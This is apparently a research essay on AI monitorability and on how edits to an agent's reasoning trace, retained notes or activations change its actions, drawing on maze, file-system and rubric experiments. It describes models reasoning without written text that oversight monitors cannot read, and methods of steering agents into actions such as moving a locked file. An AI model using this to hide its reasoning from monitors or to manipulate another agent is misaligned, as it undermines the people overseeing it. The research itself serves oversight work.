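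The limit has been rising quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let an overseer follow what a model is doing are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In one test, AISI gave models maths problems to solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For the models AISI had tested earlier, the estimate was at most about six minutes.

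In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning without written text improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has had only its initial training on text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next token. Developers already aim for lower perplexity, so they get more unwritten reasoning without trying to. On LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

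Wang, Low and colleagues also found that some architectural changes have this effect. The post by draganover gives the example of a looped transformer, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly is. A looped transformer runs a token through the same layers several times. This weakens the structural argument because the model can take more serial steps before it has to write anything.

A problem that once required a model to write out its working may no longer require it. If someone repeated the early-answering test on today's strongest models with the 2023 questions, the curves would probably be nearly flat. That result alone wouldn't show that editing those models' reasoning is pointless.

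### Missing text and contrary text

That conclusion doesn't follow, because truncation only removes text, and the model's other information may be enough to reach the same outcome without it. A contrary edit puts opposing text in the context, which the model has to weigh against everything else.

A toy calculation shows how far apart the two results can be. Suppose the log-odds of an agent's usual action are the sum of a contribution $s$ from the situation and a contribution $r$ from the reasoning:

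$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s + r$$

Suppose $s = 2$ and $r = 3$ for the agent's own reasoning. The agent then takes its usual action 99% of the time. If an experimenter removes the reasoning, $r$ falls to zero, but the usual action is still the most likely one, at 88%. If the experimenter instead inserts equally strong reasoning for the opposite action, $r$ becomes −3 and the probability of the usual action drops to 27%. These numbers are invented, and real models may not simply add the two terms, but an agent can plausibly have a fairly good idea of what to do without reasoning and still take reasoning into account.

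Cox and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they ran both tests on the same models and questions. They took 50 correct responses for each model and type of question. In one test, they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to the reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

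| Question type | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, mistaken reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility in sport | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Because there were only two possible answers, any changed answer was the one the inserted reasoning supported. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its answer in 6% of cases when the reasoning was missing and in 78% when it was wrong. Even with only 50 cases, that gap is far too big to be noise. This was also the task where the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began. The models had, in effect, already settled on an answer, but they changed it when the inserted reasoning supported the other one.

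An experimenter who can predict a model's answer from its activations in advance still doesn't know whether editing the reasoning will change that answer. The AUC was just as high for social questions as for anachronisms, but mistaken reasoning changed far fewer answers on the social questions. Perhaps a false claim about when something was invented is easier to accept than a false claim about what is rude.

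Lanham and colleagues' figures give some support to the same conclusion. Inserting mistakes produced a higher AOC than truncation on all eight question sets, including the easiest set, where the values were 0.07 and 0.02. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment did not control for randomness in the reasoning the model wrote after each mistake.

The Cox experiment also has limitations. Its prompts included four worked examples in which the answer followed from the reasoning, which may have made the models more likely to follow whatever reasoning came next. The models were also small and had no special training in reasoning, and a stronger model might detect more of the planted errors.

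The result also depends on how the reasoning is removed. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 83% of deduction questions correctly with reasoning and 72% when the prompt told it to give only the answer. These figures imply that, without reasoning, it should have missed at least about 13% of the questions it got right with reasoning. Yet replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed none of its 50 answers. This is probably because the ellipsis version kept the reasoning in the worked examples, which gave the model a template to learn from, while the answer-only version removed it.

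Even if truncating the reasoning changes a model's answer, editing the reasoning may not steer it. On the sports questions, removing the reasoning changed 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers, but mistaken reasoning changed only 16%. A model without the reasoning may guess, and some guesses will differ from the original answer.

### Contrary text that models override

Models don't always follow contrary text, and the clearest counterexamples come from structured reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model fills in a form and then gives a decision that follows from the form by a fixed rule. In the chemistry task, the model marks a student's answer against a rubric of six to eight true-or-false items, each worth a certain number of points, and then gives the total. The fixed rule makes it clear what following an edit would look like. If an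 experimenter flips an item worth two points from true to false, the total should fall by exactly two.

They ran 12 open models on this task and three others: checking a claim through a list of yes-or-no questions, checking a statement against a table with a query, and predicting a program's output from a step-by-step record of its variables. They edited the form, left the original input in place, and asked for a new decision. They used the models' ordinary mode, with Qwen3's built-in reasoning switched off.

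The main measure was the difference between how often a decision matched the model's own form and how often it matched both the original and the edited form. On three of the four tasks this gap averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points. Behind the average, larger models did better on one task and worse on others. These are the shares of decisions that matched the edited form for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models:

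| Task | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubric | 26% | 83% |
| Claim checking | 73% | 12% |
| Program output | 26% | 17% |

Models find it hard to score accurately without the rubric. Even with the standard rubric prompt, they gave the right score only 28% of the time on average, and a bigger model mostly gets better at adding up the points. When the task is to run a program, the source code and input are still in the prompt, so a model that is good at code can work out the result from those and disregard the edited record. The large Qwen3 model's outputs agreed with its own record 74% of the time. If nobody had edited the record, that agreement could easily have been mistaken for dependence on it.

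The models also followed edits that made a correct form wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. This is a disadvantage for anyone who hopes to repair an agent's reasoning by hand.

Telling the models that someone might have altered the form, and that the form should take priority, helped only sometimes. With the most forceful instruction, Qwen3-8B was consistent both before and after the edit in 63% of rubric cases, up from 52%, but in 21% of claim-checking cases, down from 31%. Training on examples of following edits raised the rubric figure to 73% but barely changed the claim-checking figure.

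Letting a tool do the last step made a much bigger difference. The model passed the form to a program that applied the rule, instead of working out the decision itself, and in most cases the gap then fell below three percentage points. Somov and colleagues take this to mean that much of the original failure was difficulty with the calculation. That's plausible for adding up a rubric, but less so for code, where they themselves argue that capable models had been ignoring the record. The tool version is also a less demanding test, since a model can pass it by copying the edited form into the call.

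An agent's work, though, is often mostly copying. A command to move a file needs the file's name, and if the name is in the reasoning, the agent will probably reuse it. Somov and colleagues' results suggest that an edit is more likely to affect what the agent does when it changes something the agent will copy into its next command than when it changes a premise the agent can check against its history.

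## Replacing a whole trace, a single statement or an earlier note

Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system study gives unusually complete evidence on how much text an editor has to change to affect what an agent does. When they replaced a whole trace, the agent's next command nearly always followed the replacement. When they reversed only the trace's statements of fact, the command almost never changed. They also measured how much an agent relies on notes from its earlier turns, which gives some idea of what editing those notes would do.

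### The task in more detail

The agent has at most eight turns and issues one command per turn. It can list a directory, check one file's lock, lock or unlock a file, move it, delete it, or finish. It must archive the unlocked log files and make sure that report.txt ends up locked. The background job toggles a randomly chosen lock three times per episode, announcing the file but not its new state. Checking a lock uses a turn, so an efficient agent works out the current state from the opening list and the announcements. A command to move a locked file fails, but the counts below still include it as a move.

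Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are open models of similar size from different generations. Both can issue a command with or without reasoning first, so the experimenters could switch reasoning off without changing the model. Qwen3-8B reasons at much greater length, with a median of 1,717 tokens per trace on one set of saved prompts, compared with 162 for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Swapping whole traces

For the main swap, Mouseli and Moayedi chose saved prompts in which a log file was waiting to be archived and nothing after the opening list mentioned its lock. They made two copies of each prompt that differed only in the lock's value in that list, and swapped the model's reasoning between them. They then forced the model to act immediately after the reasoning, so it couldn't reread the history and retract anything.

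Neither model ever moved the locked file when using its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the unlocked copy, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104.

As a follow rate, 43 of 114 is 38%, which looks mediocre, but the denominator is misleading. Most of the traces written for the unlocked copy didn't lead to moving that file on that turn, since the agent had other things it could do first. Even when the file really was unlocked and Qwen3-8B used its own reasoning, it moved the file in only 45 pairs. That is the realistic ceiling for a swap, and with a floor of zero the share of the possible effect is

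$$\frac{43-0}{45-0} \approx 0.96$$

All 43 pairs also appear to be among the 45. For a given trace, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs, and the difference between 45 and 43 already accounts for two. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap reached the ceiling of 41.

Mouseli and Moayedi later repeated the swap on new pairs and on pairs in which the background job had toggled the file once. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

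| Pairs | Model | Unlocked file, own reasoning | Locked file, own reasoning | Locked file, swapped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toggle, first set | Qwen3-8B | 45 of 114 | 0 | 43 |
| No toggle, first set | Qwen3.5-9B | 41 of 104 | 0 | 41 |
| No toggle, second set | Qwen3-8B | 59 of 122 | 0 | 59 |
| No toggle, second set | Qwen3.5-9B | 157 of 303 | 0 | 155 |
| One toggle | Qwen3-8B | 37 of 122 | 4 | 39 |
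| One toggle | Qwen3.5-9B | 12 of 303 | 7 | 12 |

The first set was flawed because its filter also excluded prompts after which the original agent acted on the file in question, which left out some of the situations where a move was most likely. The second set avoided this by using only information from before the action. The ceilings rose, and the swaps still reached them or came within two.

The history still had some influence in the expected direction, but rarely enough to change the command. On the locked history, Qwen3-8B's average log-probability for the move command was −29.3 with its own reasoning and −13.6 with the swapped reasoning. Reversing the history while keeping the original reasoning raised the average from −29.3 to only −21.8.

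A swapped trace doesn't make an agent move files indiscriminately, either. In the same test on report.txt, which the task gives the agent no reason to move, no combination of history and trace produced more than one move. The swap seems to transfer whatever plan the other trace contained.

That also explains the odd last row of the table. In the toggled pairs, the swap redirected Qwen3-8B about as much as before. For Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the number of moves only from 7 to 12, but 12 was that model's ceiling.

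Reasoning seems to have made Qwen3.5-9B more cautious about toggled files without making it much better at working out their state. Without reasoning, it moved the currently locked file in 98 of the 303 pairs. Reasoning cut that to 7, but the number of correct moves barely changed, from 13 to 12. In 111 of the locked cases, the model checked the file instead. Mouseli and Moayedi also asked both models directly about locks whose last written value was out of date. Reasoning raised the AUC of Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.28, which is worse than guessing, to 0.77, while Qwen3.5-9B's stayed at 0.56. Qwen3.5-9B's traces about toggled files rarely reached a decision to move anything, so they would give little direction to a run that received them.

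### Changing only the fact

The swap replaced the whole trace, including its facts, line of argument and plan. To test whether changing the facts alone would be enough to change what a model did, Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in each model's own trace.

Their matching rule matched the file's name, followed by a colon or a word like "is" or "remains", then "locked" or "unlocked". It skipped questions, goals and conditional sentences, because "if beta.log is locked" isn't a claim that the file is locked. As a control, they put the same lock words in capitals, which changes the tokens but not the meaning.

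The edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. Among the traces written for a locked file, the rule edited 107 from Qwen3-8B and 78 from Qwen3.5-9B, and neither model moved the file after any of these edits. Among the traces written for an unlocked file, where the edit should have prevented moves, Qwen3-8B moved the file 41 times with the edit and 42 times without it, and Qwen3.5-9B moved it 30 times in both cases.

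The edit shifted the models' probabilities, but not enough to change the command. After each trace, the experimenters asked whether the file was locked and subtracted the log-probability of "unlocked" from that of "locked". For Qwen3-8B's locked files, this score fell from 8.3 with the control edit to 2.5 with the real one. The real edit also raised the log-probability of the move command by 4.2, about 28% of the increase from the full swap on the same pairs.

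One trace from Qwen3.5-9B shows what went wrong. The original evidently had alpha.log as locked, with a reminder not to touch it, and report.txt as the only unlocked file. Then:

1. The edit reversed the lock word, so the trace now listed alpha.log as unlocked.
2. The reminder stayed, which left the trace with the odd entry "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)".
3. The sentence naming report.txt as the only unlocked file also stayed, although it now contradicted the list.
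4. The agent locked report.txt.

The task called for archiving alpha.log if it was unlocked. But the model had decided what to do before the edit, and the forced action gave it no chance to decide again, so it carried out its original decision.

Mouseli and Moayedi take this as a sign that the action depends on the trace's conclusions and plan. They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The matching rule missed statements that use a pronoun or cover several files at once, such as one that lists alpha.log and gamma.log as locked. Some edited traces therefore still contained the original fact, which may partly explain why Qwen3-8B on average still gave "locked" a higher probability. The study also didn't test the opposite edit, which would change the plan and leave the fact alone. If changing "don't touch" to "move this one" made the agent move a file that its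 trace still listed as locked, the evidence that the action depends on conclusions and plan would be much stronger.

A fact can affect a model's decision more when the model hasn't yet drawn a conclusion from it. Somov and colleagues gave the model an edited form, and it still had to write the decision that followed from the form. Qwen3-8B's decisions matched the edited form in 71% of cases for chemistry rubrics, 49% for table queries, 41% for claim checking and 35% for program traces. These rates are much higher than the roughly one pair in a hundred for moving files, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

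Someone who wants to change a fact in an agent's reasoning has two obvious ways to avoid the alpha.log problem. They can rewrite everything that depends on the fact, including the plan, or they can cut the trace off just after the changed fact and let the model continue reasoning from there, as Lanham and colleagues did with their inserted mistakes. The second way takes less writing, but it gives the model a chance to check the fact against the history.

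### Correct facts without a plan

If an agent's actions depend mostly on the conclusions in its reasoning, then giving it the right facts should help less than one might expect. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved prompts per model. They kept the history fixed and varied only the text before the command. One version of that text was a complete and correct table of every file's lock and location. The table below gives the number of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the lock rule.

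| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the model's own tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of the files | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The correct table gave the models all the information they needed, and they answered questions about the locks almost perfectly. But Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about a third of its attempts, often by moving a file that the table listed as locked. With the table, it issued 148 move commands and checked a file's lock 18 times, compared with 79 move commands and 155 checks with no reasoning. The violation rate per attempt fell, but the total number of violations rose from 21 to 32.

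The model's own reasoning apparently connects the state of the files to the commands that the task allows, which the table doesn't do. The same gap shows up in episodes that the agents played from start to finish. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, it moved a file whose last written state was "locked" and which no toggle had changed since, so it didn't have to work out the file's state.

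The experimenters put the table after an empty reasoning block, not inside the reasoning, which complicates comparing it with an edit. If they had put the same table in the middle of a trace and let the model continue freely, the model might well have produced a good plan.

### How long earlier reasoning stays in the prompt

The edits so far have all been to reasoning for the current turn. Whether an agent's reasoning from earlier turns is still there to edit depends on the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the single text a model receives.

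Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template keeps the model's reasoning after the latest user message and removes any earlier reasoning. Tool results don't count as user messages, so an agent that makes ten tool calls in a row keeps its reasoning until the user sends another message.

In the file-system task, each observation arrived as a user message, so the default template removed the old reasoning on every turn. Qwen3's template would have kept the reasoning if the observations had arrived as tool results.

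Whether a model's template keeps earlier reasoning by default has also changed between generations. The model card for Qwen3.5-4B advises developers to leave old reasoning out of the history, and the model's template does so. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, keeps the reasoning from all earlier messages by default, which Qwen says makes an agent's decisions more consistent and saves it from repeating work. DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning only when it is calling tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026). An experimenter who edits an old trace without checking the template could be measuring the effect of text that the model never received.

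Templates normally keep the visible reply from each turn, though. In the file-system task, the reply was often a sentence or two of explanation followed by the command. Mouseli and Moayedi call this retained text the agent's notes. In one set of episodes, 72% of Qwen3-8B's turns and 83% of Qwen3.5-9B's had a note that included some reasoning.

### Outdated notes and fresh reasoning

In complete episodes, an agent that reasoned on every turn benefited little from its earlier reasoning. Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 22.8% of its attempts when it acted directly and in 1.9% when it reasoned each turn with all its old reasoning and notes removed. The rate was 1.4% when the old text was kept, but that difference could be chance.

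Keeping the old text did have some benefits. In episodes twice as long, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 53% to 65%. With the old text kept, Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters per turn instead of 8,300, which suggests that it was reusing some of its earlier reasoning.

When agents acted without reasoning first, keeping their earlier notes cut violations across 400 saved decisions from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B. Part of the improvement came from doing less. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files when it acted directly with its full earlier reasoning and notes, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and could see only its past commands.

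The wording of the notes also mattered, consistent with the alpha.log example. The experimenters sorted the sentences in the notes by whether they mentioned a lock state, an action, or both, then kept only one type at a time. Qwen3.5-9B made 6 violations per 100 decisions when the notes gave only lock states, and 2 when each sentence combined a lock state with an action. Qwen3-8B also made fewer violations with the combined sentences, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

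But notes can go out of date. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi selected points where the latest note on a log file correctly listed it as unlocked. They compared the agent's next command with and without a new announcement that the job had just toggled that file, which meant it was now locked. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent moved the file without and with the announcement.

| Agent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
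|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 → 10 | 32 → 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 → 31 | 33 → 17 |
| Reasoning, notes removed | 36 → 19 | 46 → 13 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 → 21 | 40 → 1 |

Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly kept acting on the outdated note. It moved the newly locked file 31 times with the note and 10 times without it. The note had no such effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file 17 times with its notes and 20 times without them.

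The experimenters also ran the reverse case, in which the note gave the file as locked and the toggle unlocked it. They combined the two into an update sensitivity, which counts a change as positive if the agent's behavior shifts in the direction of the new lock state. For Qwen3-8B with notes, the unlocking toggle raised moves from 3 to 9 without reasoning and from 0 to 19 with it, so the sensitivities are

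$$\frac{(36-31)+(9-3)}{150} \approx 0.07 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(52-21)+(19-0)}{150} \approx 0.33$$

Fresh reasoning made the agent much more responsive to the event, but Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file 21 times. One of the researchers read all 21 traces and found that in every case the job had toggled the same file at least once before. In eleven of them, the model noted that the file had been toggled "again" but wrongly concluded that it was unlocked.

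To help the model tell the events apart, the experimenters labelled each announcement with the command it followed and added a sentence to the instructions saying that every announcement was a separate event. In a new run, this cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels made no clear difference when the model didn't reason, apparently because it has to write something out before it can use them.

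### What this suggests about editing past turns

None of these experiments edited an earlier note and then observed what the agent did. In the toggle experiment, the notes were true when the model wrote them, and the world changed afterward. An edited note would be false from the start, and the history might contradict it more plainly.

The study's closest test was of Qwen3-8B's answers. The experimenters took 300 saved prompts per file and reversed every visible statement about whether the file was locked. For beta.log, the AUC of the model's answers against the true state fell from 0.93 to 0.17, so the answers followed the rewritten text. But the edit changed the environment's observations along with any notes, and the test measured answers, not commands. Results with the correct table of files had already shown that the two can differ widely. They also depended on activations at different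 positions. When the experimenters copied activations between the locked and unlocked versions of a prompt, the answer depended mostly on positions inside the question, while the command depended much more on positions in the earlier history.

My best reading of the evidence would be too strong if it gave a number, but some predictions seem reasonable.

An edit to an old note should affect an agent most when the agent acts without reasoning first, particularly if the edit changes a planned action and not just a fact. It should have less effect when the agent reasons afresh and can still see the original observations, but it can still mislead the agent if the agent uses the note as a premise.

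The effect probably also varies a lot between models. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns in a standard test of multi-turn tool calling, while keeping the actions and their results. Qwen3-8B completed 34.4% of sessions with its old reasoning and 34.9% without it. Baichuan-M2-32B's completion rate fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the rates of two other models with 32 billion parameters barely changed.

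Qwen3-8B's score stayed stable, but the model did some extra work without its old reasoning. In one session, it completed the task in 6 tool calls with that reasoning and 410 without it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also found that keeping the reasoning improved results by roughly 3–5% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on multi-turn tasks from the same family of tests. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* found mixed results in conversation. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average result in three of the four dialogue settings tested and raised it in one.

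Lost information alone can't easily explain Baichuan's collapse, because every action and result was still in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that the old reasoning keeps some models on track from one turn to the next. It may also be that Baichuan had never learned to work from a history without the reasoning. In that case it might cope well with a rewritten trace, and might even follow it. Deleting the reasoning can't show how the model would respond to a rewritten one, for the same reason that truncating it couldn't predict the effect of contrary text within a single turn.

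Edited reasoning is rarely an issue on some hosted models. Where Anthropic ties a block of reasoning to everything before it, changing an earlier message makes the later blocks unusable, so an outsider who edits an old note also loses the reasoning that came after it.

In the file-system task, the full record of observations and commands stayed in the prompt, so an agent that reasoned could in principle catch any false note. Many agents that work for hours have to summarize or drop old observations to save space. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that retained reasoning may matter more for such agents. If the opening list of locks is gone and only a note records that beta.log was locked, an agent that reasons afresh has nothing to check the note against.

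## Choosing when to insert text

Most of the edits described so far came at the end of a trace, just before the model had to act. An editor can also insert text much earlier, while the model's preference is still changing, but the model then has more time to overrule the edit. The maze study by Okcu and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence on timing. They measured which move the model preferred at many points in its reasoning, then tried to change that preference.

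### Following a preference through the trace

In the maze, gpt-oss-20b has to collect a key to get through a door. The maze is a nine-by-nine text grid with 39 cells the agent can stand on. On each turn, the model receives the whole grid and a line about whether it holds the key, then reasons and chooses left, right, up or down. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The prompt contains nothing from earlier turns, so only reasoning from the current turn can affect a move.

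The model wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning to choose each move from four options. Okcu and colleagues cut each reasoning trace at up to 80 points, usually about 20 tokens apart, and made the model choose a move at each cut. This gave them 98,310 readings of the four moves' probabilities from 1,276 decisions.

The preferred move at a cut is the one with the highest probability. If $\hat a_k$ is the preferred move at cut $k$, the commitment point is

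$$k^* = \min\{k : \hat a_j = \hat a_k \text{ for all } j \ge k\}$$

Suppose the readings are "up", "right", "up", "right", "right", "right". The commitment point is the fourth reading, because the preference never changes after it. Nobody could have known this at the fourth reading, because the model had also preferred "right" at the second and then switched back to "up".

The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace. Before that, the model's preferred move had switched six times on average. The chance that it would differ at the next reading fell gradually, from 13.3% in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last tenth. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch was 8.9%.

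A fixed rule, such as inserting text at the halfway mark, would suit few individual traces. The median commitment point was 0.32 of the way through for the shortest quarter of traces and 0.60 for the longest quarter. It also varied with the move the agent chose. When the agent chose "right", that move had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, and the median commitment point was 0.39. When the agent chose "down", that move had an average starting probability of 0.14, and the median commitment point was 0.61.

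Someone following the trace would usually notice the choice much later than it appears in the readings. In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues found a concluding sentence that named the eventual move, with no later sentence naming a different one. In all but one of these decisions, the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. The strict definition probably lengthens this lead, because a statement of the choice doesn't count if the trace later mentions a rejected alternative. The text does contain earlier hints, as the first mention of any candidate move came at a median position of 0.30, and only 37% of decisions had settled before it.

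### Reasoning from another decision

For their transplants, Okcu and colleagues paired the grid from one decision with the reasoning trace from another decision that had led to a different move. The maze layout was always the same, so the two situations differed only in where the agent stood and whether it had the key or had opened the door. They tested 396 of these pairs, inserting roughly the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the other decision's trace and making the model choose a move immediately afterwards.

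At all three lengths, the model favored the move that matched the transplanted reasoning. That move's average probability was between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the grid. With 90% of the trace, the transplanted reasoning's move was the most probable in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, where the grid and the reasoning matched the same move, so the grid still had some influence.

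These pairs vary how much transplanted reasoning the model receives, but it always replaces the model's own reasoning from the start, so they are weak evidence about when to interrupt a trace. They do suggest that a short opening can produce most of the effect. That is a bit surprising, because the model's own preference was usually still weak that early in its reasoning. The transplanted traces may have come from decisions that were settled unusually early.

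Warning the model had little effect. When the researchers appended an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning, the forced move changed in 5.8% of cases and became the intended move in 1.0%.

### One contrary sentence

A second experiment is better evidence on timing because it kept the model's own reasoning and added only one sentence at the cut. Okcu and colleagues chose 240 cuts, spread evenly over six levels of confidence, meaning the probability of the move the model would eventually make. At each cut, they wrote a sentence in favor of the second most probable move. It began with a double-check and continued, "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is", followed by the direction.

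In 39 cases the model would have ended up making the runner-up move anyway, so the main analysis covers the other 201.

| Confidence before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Subtracting this leaves a net effect of about 53 percentage points even at the highest confidence level. The real effect at that level is probably larger, because the 9.6% covers all confidence levels and includes switches to any other move.

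The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because confidence refers to the move the model eventually makes. When that confidence is low, the model may currently prefer a different move. In some of those cases, the inserted sentence may only have replaced one move the model was going to abandon with another.

The 62.5% comes from 25 of 40 cuts, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 47% to 78%, but the drop from 90% is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of these cuts were presumably past the commitment point, where the model's own further reasoning stops changing its preference. The inserted sentence still redirected the model in more than half of the 40 cuts, so someone else's text can change the preference even after that point.

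The effects of confidence and lateness are hard to separate because confidence rises as the trace goes on. The inserted sentence had less effect when confidence was higher (rank correlation −0.42) and when the insertion came later in the trace (−0.44). When Okcu and colleagues controlled for position, the correlation with confidence shrank to −0.18. Confidence seems to have some effect of its own, but a late insertion may also work less well because there is more earlier text to outweigh it.

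All these figures are for a sentence that directly recommends a move. A sentence that only misstated a fact about the maze might have much less effect. In a subset of decisions, the researchers also asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door as its reasoning progressed. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with an answer switching between right and wrong. In three other decisions, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. The researchers asked these questions separately from the decisions, so the answers may reflect information that the model hadn't used to choose a move. Still, the pattern fits the file-system results, where reversing the facts in a trace almost never changed the command.

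### The model had to act at once

The biggest limitation of both experiments is that they used only forced actions, so the model had no chance to retract the inserted text. The inserted direction also came last in the trace, just before the request for an answer, so the model may partly have copied the most recent direction word. The neutral sentence can't rule this out because it named no direction. A sentence that named the runner-up only to reject it would have been a useful extra control.

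This matters for timing in particular, because an early insertion leaves the model much more room to change its mind. Suppose that an early sentence always switches the preference but the model later retracts it 60% of the time, while a late one switches it 62.5% of the time and the model retracts it 10% of the time. The retraction rates are invented. The final follow rates would be

$$1.00 \times 0.40 = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.625 \times 0.90 \approx 0.56$$

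Early insertion would look better than late insertion with forced actions, but worse with free continuation. With different retraction rates, the ranking could be the same in both cases. The maze experiments give no estimate of those rates.

### Editing activations instead

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the move without editing the text, by working on the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the request for an answer. A small network could predict from these activations how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on new trajectories. Predictions based on the length of the trace reached 0.64, and those based on position reached 0.37.

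Their edits had much less effect than the inserted sentences:

- Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases. A random direction of the same size also did so in 3.6%.
- Replacing a small part of the activations with the matching part from a trace that favored another move never produced that move.
- Replacing the entire 12-token state at one layer changed the move in 25.0% of cases, and in 20.8% the new move was the one that the donor trace favored. These figures are for the best layer tested.

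Inserting a sentence was clearly the best of the methods tested for redirecting this model in this maze, but that doesn't show that text is generally more effective. The inserted sentence named the desired move and passed through every layer of the network, while the activation edits altered a short stretch of the trace and left the model with access to everything written before it. The prediction result also gave little reason to expect control, since knowing how decided a model is doesn't reveal which internal change would make it go left. Okcu and colleagues also had no direction already known to steer this model, so they couldn't check whether their steering method worked on it at all.

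Steering has worked much better elsewhere. *Therefore I am. I Think* used activations from just before the reasoning began to compute a direction for calling a tool, then added it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. At the strongest settings, with reasoning switched on, this flipped the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and whether the steering was toward or away from calling a tool. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. In one example, the user requested a song and the only tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally declined, but with steering it set the volume to 100.

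That work covered Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. It left gpt-oss-20b out of the steering tests because that model is a mixture of experts and would need a different technique. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Steering also barely worked on gpt-oss-20b when Cox and colleagues tried it. The weak effect of activation edits in the maze may therefore be largely due to this particular model.

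### Whether late edits fail elsewhere

Other researchers have found early commitment on exam questions and maths problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to track it in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained a probe, a small network that predicts the final answer from the activations, forced the models to answer early, and had another model read the trace and report any answer that the text had indicated so far.

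On the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% at the first step and never fell below that. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy started near chance on all three measures and rose gradually. A model apparently commits to an answer early more often when it can recall the answer.

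A probe on its own can be misleading here. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines traces that discuss a wrong candidate before naming the right one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate in a synthetic task, a probe identified that word 96.6% of the time. At the same points, a probe for the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. So a probe that seems to detect a decision may be detecting the next word. But with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a different probe detected the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate mentioned. Boppana and colleagues' forced answers also agree with their probes, so their result for easy questions is probably sound.

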